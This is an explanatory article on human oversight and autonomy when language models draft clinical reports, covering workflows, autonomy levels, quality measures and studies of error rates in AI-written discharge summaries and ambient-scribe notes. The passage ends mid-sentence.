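# Human oversight and autonomy when language models draft clinical reports

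## What does it mean for a language model to draft a clinical report?

A clinical report is a document about a patient that enters the medical record or goes to another reader, such as a discharge summary, referral letter, visit note or radiology report. Writing these reports takes up much of a clinician's day. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, cite a large American study in which physicians spent about 49% of their working time on electronic records and other desk work. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, can also write these reports, and hospitals have been testing them for several years. In December 2023 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic records, offered its customers a test version of a tool that summarises a hospital stay. Small, Austrian and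 colleagues (2025) evaluated the tool at New York University in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*.

The draft is the text a model produces before any clinician has changed it. At sign-off, a clinician authenticates the finished report and becomes accountable for it. Depending on how a hospital organises the work between draft and sign-off, a clinician can rewrite the draft line by line, skim it or (at least in principle) never see it, and other models can check and revise it.

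### The reports and their readers

| Report | Writer | Source | Main reader | What the reader decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | A hospital doctor, often a junior one | Notes, results and medication records from one stay | The family doctor | Which medicines to continue, which tests and follow-up to arrange |
| Referral letter | A clinician who wants a colleague's help | The consultation and the patient's record | The specialist or service that receives it | Whether to take the patient on, and how soon |
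| Visit note | The clinician who saw the patient | The conversation and the examination | The same clinician at the next visit, and colleagues | How to carry on with treatment |
| Radiology report | A radiologist | The images, earlier scans and the question on the request | The clinician who ordered the scan | Diagnosis, treatment, further imaging |

The discharge summary condenses the most material. A long or complicated stay can generate hundreds of notes (*What's in a Summary?*, 2021). About 80% of the data in an electronic record is free text, and one clinician often has to compile the summary even though a whole team gave the care (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, 2026). The narrative core of the document, which Americans call the hospital course, covers what the doctors did and why, and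 what has to happen after discharge (*Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, 2024).

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the visit note from the recording. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *For the record*. A microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition transcribes it, a language model drafts the note, and the clinician reviews and approves the note before it goes into the record. If speech recognition gets a word wrong, the wrong word reaches the language model as if someone had said it. The scribe can also draft a referral letter from the same recording.

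A radiology report has two main parts. The findings describe what the images show, and the impression, at the end, explains what the findings mean. A model can write the findings from the images if it can process them, or it can use text alone to condense a radiologist's dictated findings into an impression.

### One discharge summary, from the ward to the family doctor

An invented patient, a woman of 74, comes into hospital with pneumonia. On the second day the ward team discovers atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes, and starts her on apixaban, a drug that prevents clots. Her kidney function then drops. The doctors stop ramipril, her blood pressure tablet, and write in the notes that the family doctor should repeat the kidney test in a week, before restarting ramipril. She goes home on the sixth day.

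By then her record holds the admission history, a ward-round entry for each day, a pharmacist's comments, blood results and an X-ray report. A junior doctor, who may have met her only that morning, reads these documents and works out from them what happened. The British template, *Transfer of Care* by the Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB), divides the summary into 22 sections. The hospital's record system should be able to fill in many of these automatically, such as diagnoses, medications, results and the patient's details. The person completing the template adds the clinical summary and the "plan and requested actions". Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that April Liang, a hospital physician there, estimates that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes.

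The doctor signs the summary and the hospital sends it to the family doctor. NHS England's *2026/27 NHS Standard Contract* (2026) gives hospitals in England 24 hours from discharge to get it there. The family doctor adds apixaban to the repeat prescriptions, leaves ramipril off and books the kidney blood test. Local guidance from South East London ICS, a regional NHS partnership, requires a separate, visible box for such requests, with a named person responsible for each and a due date where one applies. If the test is missing from both the box and the text, the family doctor may have no other prompt to order it.

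A model can enter this sequence at several points:

- **During the stay.** Clinicians at New York University keep a running summary of each admission, which flows automatically into the discharge template. A model can do the condensing as the notes accumulate.
- **Overnight.** In a ten-week pilot that began in August 2025, Stanford physicians received a fresh draft for each of their patients by secure email every morning. The model behind it was Gemini 2.5 Pro.
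- **At discharge.** GPT-4 drafted only the clinical summary and the plan in the system that Carenzo and colleagues built at Imperial College Healthcare in London, and the other sections lay outside its task.
- **Just before sign-off.** A checking model, one that looks for errors in a report already written, can compare the draft with the notes.

At whatever stage it is used, the model has only the information that the surrounding software passes to it. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool tested with GPT-4o at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. The tool received clinical notes, the problem list, coded events and basic demographic data. It received laboratory results and scans only if somebody had mentioned them in a note. If the woman with pneumonia had a kidney result that was in the laboratory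 system but not in any note, such a tool would not have received it.

### Extracting, summarising and interpreting

These three tasks leave the model different amounts of judgement, and a single report can call for all of them.

Extraction copies a fact from the record into the report, such as the name of a drug or the date of admission. The tool in Takayama and colleagues' trial at Kyoto University Hospital works largely this way. Its templates contain instructions in curly brackets, and the model replaces each one with the information it retrieves. The developers chose a small, fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, partly because they thought such a constrained task didn't need a larger one. Extraction still requires some judgement, for instance when the record lists two doses of the same drug and only one is current.

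A summary has to leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues note that, unlike plain transcription, this takes clinical judgement about what the next reader can do without. A summary might reduce six days of entries about the woman's oxygen level to a clause, or omit them, but it has to include the kidney test.

Interpretation adds a conclusion that the source does not state. "The infection probably triggered the atrial fibrillation" is an interpretation unless it repeats what a clinician, such as a cardiologist, wrote in the notes, in which case it is a summary. The impression of a radiology report is inherently interpretive. Developers of discharge tools often try to prevent the model from interpreting. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) restricted their system in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* to information already in the notes and excluded new medical recommendations.

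The restriction is hard to enforce, since a single "because" or "due to" can add an interpretation. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated family-practice records, describes a model's summary that correctly reported an increase in metformin dose but gave a plausible, incorrect reason for it, "worsening control" of diabetes. The clinician who checked the record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the lower one, and that the blood test for diabetic control had not yet been done.

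### Omissions, unsupported statements and inaccuracies

An omission is a clinically relevant fact that is in the source but missing from the report. In the invented case, a summary has an omission if it covers the pneumonia and the apixaban but leaves out the repeat kidney test.

An unsupported statement has no basis in the source. For example, the summary for the family doctor might include the statement that the patient "received advice to stop smoking" when neither smoking nor advice appears in the notes. Researchers call this a hallucination, a confabulation or an error of commission.

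An inaccuracy is a fact in the source that the report misstates. For example, the notes record that the doctors stopped ramipril, but the summary states that they halved the dose.

Real errors are often less clear-cut. In the Stanford pilot, a draft correctly reported that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the tablets were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. A reader would think the tablets were the rest of the treatment. The physician on the ward thought moderate harm likely, while independent reviewers saw no risk. Grolleau and colleagues describe a similar inaccuracy from a test of systems built on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and other models. A summary presented a patient's switch from one anticoagulant, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban, as a first prescription, leaving out the earlier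 treatment and whatever reason the doctors had for the change.

Studies label errors differently, which makes their published rates hard to compare. The Stanford pilot counted hallucinations separately from inaccuracies. The Kyoto trial counted any text that was factually incorrect or inconsistent with the record as a hallucination, so its category includes both unsupported statements and inaccuracies. The New York standard for a "confabulation-free" summary likewise covers every kind of erroneous entry. The same set of drafts could have a hallucination rate of 2% under the narrow definition and 10% under the broad one.

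### The arrangements under comparison

In the *clinician alone* case, a clinician writes the report without a model. This is the baseline, but clinicians also leave things out and make mistakes.

*Model alone* means that people judge or use the draft without a clinician editing it. Under *clinician review*, a clinician reads the draft, corrects it and takes responsibility for it. Some studies call this clinician-in-the-loop. The Kyoto trial, which ran in February and March 2025, compared both with unaided writing. Seventeen physicians wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for the same six simulated patients. One group wrote from scratch with templates, and the other edited drafts from the model. The researchers kept a copy of each unedited draft to grade as a third group.

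A *multi-agent pipeline* produces one report through several model calls with separate roles. In MedAgentBrief, a pipeline built by Grolleau and colleagues, the model first drafts a summary from only the admission note and the last progress note. It then goes through the remaining progress notes in date order, adds what matters from each and tags every new statement with the note it came from. In a last pass, it looks for unsupported claims and removes or softens them. For comparison, the researchers also gave the same models all the notes at once with a single instruction.

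*MARCH* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes reports on CT scans. A "resident" agent writes the first draft, and agents in more senior roles, modeled on a hospital hierarchy, refine it. In the published examples, the senior agents delete doubtful observations, such as small nonspecific nodules, which brings the text closer to the reference report. Deleting a mention of a nodule removes an unsupported statement if there is no nodule, but creates an omission if there is one.

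In a *pipeline followed by review*, a clinician edits the pipeline's output. The Stanford pilot put this arrangement into live use, sending MedAgentBrief summaries in morning emails to eleven physicians, who were free to ignore them.

The line between a single model and a pipeline is blurred. The version of Epic's tool that Small and colleagues tested on admissions from December 2023 used GPT-3.5 to shorten each long note. GPT-4 then merged the results into daily summaries, then into lists of what had changed from one day to the next, and finally into a hospital course. The clinician sees only the final output. But every call summarises and none critiques another's output, so the tool is closer to a single model than to a pipeline. The researchers describe the chain as a workaround for the models' limited input length, and report that it often got the order of events wrong.

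### Levels of autonomy

A survey from October 2025 offers a scale for how much such systems may do. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, distinguish four levels:

- **L0, inform.** The system explains medical matters in general terms ("What is MRI?") and gives no advice on an individual patient.
- **L1, transform and aggregate.** It extracts, structures and combines information, such as the medication list from a discharge note.
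- **L2, decision support.** It makes recommendations for a particular patient but takes no action.
- **L3, agents under supervision.** It plans, calls other software and prepares orders, messages, referrals or documentation, all of which wait for a clinician's independent review and sign-off.

Ye and colleagues do not explicitly assign discharge summaries to a level, but their definitions are enough to classify most cases. A clinician writing alone falls outside the scale. A model drafting alone is at L1 as long as it only extracts and summarises, and at L2 once it offers a diagnosis or recommendation of its own. The same is true of a multi-agent pipeline, because adding model calls doesn't change what the software is allowed to do. A workflow with clinician review, whether or not it uses a pipeline, reaches L3 when the software itself gathers the chart, places a draft in the record and queues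 it for signature. The Stanford pilot used an elaborate pipeline but arguably stayed at L1, because the drafts arrived by email and nothing entered the record unless a physician put it there.

The scale therefore tracks what a system has permission to do, and gives little indication of how closely anyone reads the result. No level covers the most contentious case, a report that goes out without a clinician having read it. The survey mentions only that agents might in future carry out low-risk steps that an institution has approved in advance. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the wider field, makes the same distinction for prescriptions and tests. It assigns different levels of agency to drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously.

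### What "autonomous" has meant in studies

Most studies that describe a model's reports as autonomous or fully automated have graded unedited text but have not filed it or sent it to anyone without review. The clearest example is the Dutch evaluation, in which Mehri and colleagues call their system fully automated and write that it needed no editing by physicians. According to their own comparison of the study with routine use, the hospital switched the tool on only for the study, the researchers disabled editing, and clinicians scored the output as GPT-4o had generated it. Each of the 292 patients already had a finished summary by a physician. The hospital has since put a version into daily use, in which clinicians must review and edit the text.

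The unedited drafts in Kyoto were about fictional patients. The Imperial cases were real admissions from 2023, but reviewers were only asked hypothetically whether they would be willing to sign their name to each summary. Of the nine test cases, they said yes to three, no to one, and yes to the other five with minor changes, which would not be made if nobody reviewed the report.

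## How is the quality of a clinical report measured?

Researchers measure the quality of a draft clinical report by comparing it with a clinician's text, collecting clinicians' ratings or votes, counting errors, or measuring how much a clinician changes before sign-off. The same draft can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Text overlap

BLEU and ROUGE are automatic scores that compare a draft with a reference text, usually one that a clinician wrote. ROUGE-1, the simplest form of ROUGE, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the draft. BLEU instead measures how much of the draft appears in the reference. It is the geometric mean of the shares of the draft's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, lowered if the draft is shorter than the reference. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

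Suppose a doctor wrote this about the invented patient with pneumonia: "We stopped ramipril because her kidney function fell. Please repeat the kidney blood test in one week." Two possible drafts score as follows, ignoring punctuation:

| Draft | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "We started ramipril because her kidney function fell. Please repeat the kidney blood test in one week." | 0.94 | 0.88 |
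| "Ramipril is on hold after a drop in renal function. Renal bloods are due again in seven days." | 0.18 | 0 |

The draft with "started" matches 16 of the 17 words, but it could lead the family doctor to prescribe a drug that the hospital stopped for safety reasons. The paraphrase is correct and complete, but it shares only "ramipril", "in" and "function" with the reference. Overlap scores weight every word equally, whatever its clinical importance. They also treat the reference as the right answer, so a draft can lose points for including a fact that the doctor forgot. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) similarly object that automatic language metrics do not explicitly identify the differences that could affect patient safety.

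### Rating scales

The nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) asks a reader to score a note from 1 to 5 on nine qualities: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and consistent. The total runs from 9 to 45, as Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) explain in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*. Some items are hard to apply. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of the American veterans' health service, dropped "useful" because the researchers found its definition ambiguous, and "up to date" because they had not collected the patients' other recent notes.

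Every item counts equally towards the total score, so a well-organised note can outscore a more accurate one. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, raters scored 18 pairs of notes, one by a clinician and one by an ambient scribe. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, mostly because the scribe's notes were rated higher for organisation and thoroughness. The scribe's notes scored lower on accuracy, 4.67 against 4.83. That gap is only three rating points across all 18 pairs, too small to show that the scribe was less accurate, but a total score could hide a much larger gap.

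Raters also disagree about which notes are good. *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful* (Walker, Wang and colleagues, 2017) tested the scale on emergency department notes, some written by human scribes. Scores depended substantially on the rater, and the scale could not separate good notes from poor ones.

High raw agreement between raters can be misleading. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators scored 55 notes on a modified PDQI-9. Their scores for freedom from hallucination never differed by more than one point. Yet the intraclass correlation, which measures how far raters agree on which notes are better, was 0.00 for that item and 0.28 for accuracy (1 would be perfect agreement). This can happen when nearly every note gets a 4 or a 5, because the scores then barely distinguish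 one note from another.

Newer scales fit the task more closely. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the PDSQI-9, which they built for summaries written by language models and tested with five raters and 117 summaries. It includes items on citations and stigmatising language. The raters agreed unanimously in 87% of cases on whether a summary contained stigmatising language, but in only 8.5% on whether the notes gave any opportunity for abstraction (drawing facts together instead of listing them). *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* describes a 12-item instrument for discharge summaries, but the instrument's developers do not yet support its use for high-stakes benchmarking.

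### Votes and edits

In an acceptance vote, such as the one in the Imperial College study, clinicians say whether they would sign a draft. Their answer is close to the decision a hospital cares about, but "yes, with minor changes" could mean correcting a comma or adding a missing blood test. In a preference vote, raters choose between two texts, so one wins even if both leave out the same kidney test. Raters without the source will probably not notice the omission.

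Edit distance counts the words a clinician adds, deletes or replaces to turn the draft into the final note. Taylor and colleagues report it for a pilot of a commercial ambient scribe at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The supplier divided edits by the length of the final note. Across 960 notes the median was 9.0%, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which probably reflects their writing habits as much as the quality of the drafts they received.

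Edit distance is easy to collect, but like text overlap, it doesn't reflect the clinical importance of each change. Correcting "started" to "stopped" is a single edit, or 0.25% of a 400-word note, while rewriting a clumsy but harmless paragraph could take fifty edits. A note may also go unedited because nobody read it, rather than because it needed no changes.

### Error counts and harm ratings

Counting errors gets closer to what matters for the patient. In the Davis pilot, physicians checked 356 of their own drafts and reported omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. They counted anything missing that they would have included themselves as an omission, so the standard varied with the physician.

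They also rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk), assuming nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error rated 4 or 5. One physician gave a 4 to a false statement that the patient had diabetes, and a false statement that a patient was on methadone got a 3. Each rating may have been sensible for that patient, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective and could differ between institutions. Harm ratings also cover only errors that somebody noticed. The physicians in Davis typically did their checks about four hours after the visit.

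### An audit of three ambient scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how much an error count depends on the person or model doing the counting. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes, labelled A, B and C. Fifty-seven were mock British general-practice consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. B and C were given replayed audio. A was given transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation from different templates. This produced 565 notes, 121 of them in June 2026 and the rest from 9 to 11 August. The researchers had no version numbers for the products.

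Claude Opus 5 then searched every note in twelve passes. Eleven passes each looked for one known kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a mix-up of left and right, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The passes flagged 13,678 candidate errors. The same model rated the importance of each, and the 5,898 rated high or medium moved to the next stage.

Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, checked each remaining candidate against the full note and transcript. Both had instructions to refute a candidate if they were uncertain or if a refutation was at all defensible. They agreed to keep 423 candidates and reject 4,663. A third model, GPT-5.4, decided the 812 split votes and upheld 195 of those candidates, which brought the total to 618 verified findings. Of the 565 notes, 177 had at least one verified finding, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

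Some of the failures were serious unsupported statements. Products B and C recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, but C's note still had an examination section describing the rash. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. B's note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

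Another failure did not fit any published category. A clinician proposed a thumb spica (a splint that immobilises the thumb), immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace instead. Scribes A and B did not invent the spica, but their notes recorded it as applied. All eleven findings of this kind come from that one consultation, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

Clinicians checked only a small sample of the panel's work. Fox, a physician, judged 30 candidates without knowing the panel's decisions and upheld 20 of the 21 verified findings. A clinician with no other role in the study upheld all 12 findings in a separate sample. These results suggest that the panel raised few false alarms, but with such small samples, the share of findings that are genuine could be as low as about 76%.

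The blinded samples also contained 13 candidate errors that the panel had rated as important but rejected. The two clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The panel may have been stricter than a practising clinician would be, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them a suspected error. The samples contained no deliberately false errors, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

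### The effect of the review instruction

For the central experiment, Fox and colleagues sampled 115 notes with 1,295 candidate errors. Claude Opus 5 reviewed these candidates a second time with the same evidence and settings but a lenient instruction. The new instruction contained the question "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?" and told the model to include minor or arguable errors.

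| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the review instruction from strict to lenient raised the number of verified errors from 121 to 1,023. Every error that passed the strict review also passed the lenient one. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 under the strict instruction doubled the share of notes with an error. The panel's extra components barely changed the total.

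Neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true error rate. The strict figure is useful for finding failures that are hard to dispute, while the lenient figure is closer to what a careful colleague would want corrected. No fixed factor converts one into the other, because the instruction affects some errors more than others. For text under the wrong heading, the share of candidates that were verified rose from 4.3% to 88.5%, far more than for wrong doses or fabricated facts, which a reviewer can settle from the transcript.

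Studies by suppliers of these products also suggest that error rates depend on what reviewers count as supported. Fox and colleagues cite one in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once the reviewers accepted reasonable clinical inference as supported. Two hospitals that publish error rates of 10% and 35% may therefore have equally good scribes but different review standards.

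### Why omission shares differ

Published studies of scribes generally find that omissions are the most common error, but the share of errors that are omissions varies widely. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial products on 11 scripts. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five on 14 simulated encounters.

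| Study | System | How reviewers found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Product A | Residents who had read the scripts aloud checked the notes | 83% |
| Biro and colleagues | Product B | The same method | 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes | Graders used a list of key facts for each case | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | Clinical experts used a list of key facts for each case | 86.3% |
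| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes | Models searched for candidates and a strict panel reviewed them | 23.1% |

How graders search for errors explains some of the spread. A grader with a list of expected facts will notice every missing one, but may miss an unsupported statement about something that isn't on the list.

The measured share of omissions also depends on the threshold for verifying an error. The strict panel verified 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabricated content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions, since it is easier to dispute whether a note needed a particular fact. By simple arithmetic, the share of omissions in the same notes would have been about 44% instead of 23.1% if the panel had verified them at the same rate as fabrications.

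Studies also differ on where a fact has to appear to count as included. Fox and colleagues used a model to examine 40 possible omissions that the panel had rejected. In ten cases, the fact was elsewhere in the note. Other researchers count a fact as missing if it isn't in the required section, so they would have recorded at least some of these as omissions.

Differences in how reviewers count errors don't explain the whole range from 54% to 86%, however. The same reviewers assessed both products in Biro's study, and the omission share of errors still differed by 29 percentage points, nearly the full width of that range. Product B had fewer omissions than product A (33 against 55), but it also had more irrelevant or misplaced text (15 errors against 4), which lowered its omission share further. The published figures don't show how much of the range comes from the products and how much from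 the reviewers.

Counting the share of notes with an omission avoids the problem of a shifting total. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in Davis. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since the physicians in Davis judged their own drafts while the panel of models worked from transcripts. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), examines how well models detect omissions.

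### Limits of the audit

The scribes received no patient record. This probably inflated the error counts, because 93 of the 618 findings concern an invented name or sex and another 44 concern invented calendar dates, details that a hospital system would often supply. Without these findings, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. A real deployment could produce a different figure, since a record would also help prevent other errors and might introduce new ones.

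Findings also overlap, because several passes could report the same mistake. Using a model to group the 618 findings gave an estimate of about 265 distinct errors, while a method based on text similarity gave between 352 and 529. Double counting doesn't affect the share of notes with at least one finding, so that share is safer to quote. But it depends on the choice of consultations. It was 43.4% for the mock British consultations and 13.5% for the ten scenarios that an author wrote without knowing which documentation traps the others contained. Every count leaves out errors that none of the twelve passes proposed.

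The authors work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and their paper advises buyers to demand better evaluation. They declare this interest and say they used none of the company's commercial products in the measurements. Fox designed the study, wrote the severity scale and did most of the clinical checks himself. The team has released its prompts, its verdicts and the supporting quotes from the transcripts, but not the notes or the names of the products, so outsiders can repeat the method on other scribes but cannot recalculate the results for A, B and C.

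### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, every writer needs the same cases and the same information about them. Otherwise a scribe that handles simple visits will look better than one that handles complicated ones.

Raters should not know who or what wrote each report. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, labelled the two notes for each visit "Model 1" and "Model 2", although a physician had written one of them. Style may still reveal the author, so it would help to ask raters to guess who or what wrote each report.

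Each case also needs a clinician-written report for comparison, which the Fox audit did not have. In the Palm study, specialists wrote notes from the same recordings that the scribe used. According to Fox and colleagues, raters found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Without the second figure, a reader might blame the software for all 31%. However, everyone who wrote the Palm study has ties to the supplier, and the specialists had never met the patients, so their notes may differ from those of a treating doctor. Such comparisons are fairly common. Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Digital Scribes*, found ten studies that compared automatic summaries with clinicians' summaries, but no study in their review used an established, published validation framework.

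Finally, researchers need to state their error standard and apply it to both sets of reports. They should specify how serious an error must be to count, whether a reasonable inference counts as an unsupported statement, and whether a fact in the wrong section counts as an omission. They should also state the unit, because errors per sentence and the share of notes with an error are not comparable. The sample must also be large enough to detect the differences that matter. With 115 notes, the 95% interval around the strict panel's 27.8% ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to separate two products whose true rates differ by ten percentage points.

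## How good are unreviewed reports written from records and conversations?

In blinded comparisons, clinicians have rated unreviewed discharge summaries written by models about as highly as physicians' own, although the models left out more. The evidence on visit notes is more mixed, partly because many studies of ambient scribes have no clinician's note to compare with.

### Discharge summaries checked against the notes

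Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, studied 100 admissions to the general medical service at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2019 and 2022. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the notes from each stay, except those about the discharge, and asked it to write the narrative part of the summary. Twenty-two physicians then compared its narratives with those physicians had written at the time, without knowing which was which.

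Fourteen of the reviewers were hospital physicians, and two of them checked each pair for errors against the full set of notes. The other eight worked in primary care or nursing facilities, where such summaries usually go. They rated quality but did not look for errors. The analysis took place in July 2024.

| Average | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
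| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Unsupported statements per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of each error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

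Reviewers had no clear preference between GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and the physicians', and the differences in overall quality, unsupported statements and harm per error could be due to chance. But GPT-4 Turbo made 60% more errors than the physicians, and omissions account for about four fifths of the difference. Reviewers also rated its summaries as more harmful overall, probably because they contained more errors.

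Both harm averages are low, since a score of 1 on this scale means possible distress or inconvenience. Eleven errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. Six were in the model's summaries and five in the physicians', and ten of the eleven were omissions.

Some of the physicians' unsupported statements may be true, because a physician who has treated the patient can know things that nobody wrote down, and the reviewers had only the notes to check against. But the person who writes the summary often missed part of the stay. According to UCSF's *Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Demonstration Projects 2025* (2025), the discharging physician there is on average the last of three who looked after the patient.

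The blinding was imperfect too. The physicians' narratives contained more abbreviations and more blanked-out personal details, so some reviewers may have guessed the author.

Williams and colleagues included only stays of three to six days, partly to limit the reviewers' workload. They also excluded stays with notes longer than 31,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the version of GPT-4 available when they chose the cases could not process more. The results therefore don't apply to the long, complicated stays that are hardest to summarise.

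Models omit facts from short sources as well. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits. Each summary was based on a single clinician's note, about 800 words long on average according to the published version, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. Of the summaries, 47% had an omission, 42% an unsupported statement and 10% an inaccuracy. Only a third had no errors. Most of the unsupported statements either concerned details that the hospital had removed from the notes to protect privacy, or were invented advice about follow-up and when to come back.

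### Equal scores and more rejections in Groningen

The Dutch study by Mehri and colleagues covered a wider range of patients, but its raters had less information. Its 292 pairs of summaries came from 16 departments of the university hospital in Groningen during one week in April 2025. GPT-4o, running inside Epic's record system, wrote one summary in each pair and a physician wrote the other.

Four junior and four senior clinicians rated the summaries without knowing who had written each one. Two clinicians rated each pair of summaries, scoring completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5 and answering whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use. They did not have the patients' records.

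The median total was 14 out of 15 for both authors. GPT-4o had a median of 4.5 for completeness and 5 for conciseness, while the physicians had 5 and 4.5. Both had a median of 5 for correctness. The votes on trust were further apart:

| Would the two reviewers trust the summary? | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both would | 249 (85.3%) | 279 (95.5%) |
| One would | 34 (11.6%) | 13 (4.5%) |
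| Neither would | 9 (3.1%) | 0 |

The totals can be equal despite these votes because a high score for conciseness can offset a low one for completeness. A summary that scores 2 for completeness and 5 for each of the other qualities has a total of 12. A complete and accurate summary that rambles and scores 2 for conciseness gets the same total, even though the family doctor can still find the kidney test in it.

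A median also doesn't show how poor the worst summaries are. Twenty of the model's summaries (6.8%) received a completeness score of 2 or less. Ten of these lacked the clinical course, nine the management plan and five the medication. The median would be the same if all twenty had received the lowest possible score, because their totals were already below it. In the statistical test that Mehri and colleagues used to compare the totals, many slightly more concise summaries can similarly offset a few very poor ones.

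A hospital that planned to send out summaries without review would need to worry more about the nine that both reviewers rejected than about the median. About one in seven of the model's summaries (43) lacked the trust of at least one reviewer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they needed no editing.

Length may explain some of the poor scores. The model's summaries averaged 124 words and never exceeded 176, while the physicians' averaged 204 and ranged from 40 to 966. Summaries of nearly fixed length may suit simple stays better than complicated ones.

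Without the records, the raters could notice an omission only if it left an obvious gap, such as a missing plan. For the same reason, their finding no hallucinations is weak evidence that there were none. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors also read summaries without the full record. Family doctors therefore can't catch these errors either.

Other features of the study make the size of the gap uncertain. Most scores were close to the maximum, which makes small differences hard to detect. Some votes may reflect style, because clinicians in an earlier study by the same group could usually tell which summaries came from a model. The sample was also selective, because only 300 of the 1,065 patients the hospital discharged that week had a finished physician's letter, and the tool failed to produce a summary for six of those.

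### Visit notes compared with clinicians' notes

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, Bracken, Reilly and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11 early studies of ChatGPT and ambient scribes that they found in August 2024. Nine of the studies assessed quality, and in six of these the software's documents were as good as conventional ones or better. But three of the six did not check for invented content.

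In one study in the review, ChatGPT's patient histories averaged 35.9 out of 45 on the PDQI-9, compared with 31.6 for dictated histories and 30.4 for typed ones. But four of ChatGPT's 11 notes contained fictitious elements.

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for military veterans, published a much less favourable comparison in April 2026. According to UW Medicine (2026), part of the university where Reddy works, the researchers recorded five standardised primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the recordings. The clinicians included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, adds that six raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it. The researchers did not disclose the suppliers, so readers cannot link the scores to particular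 models.

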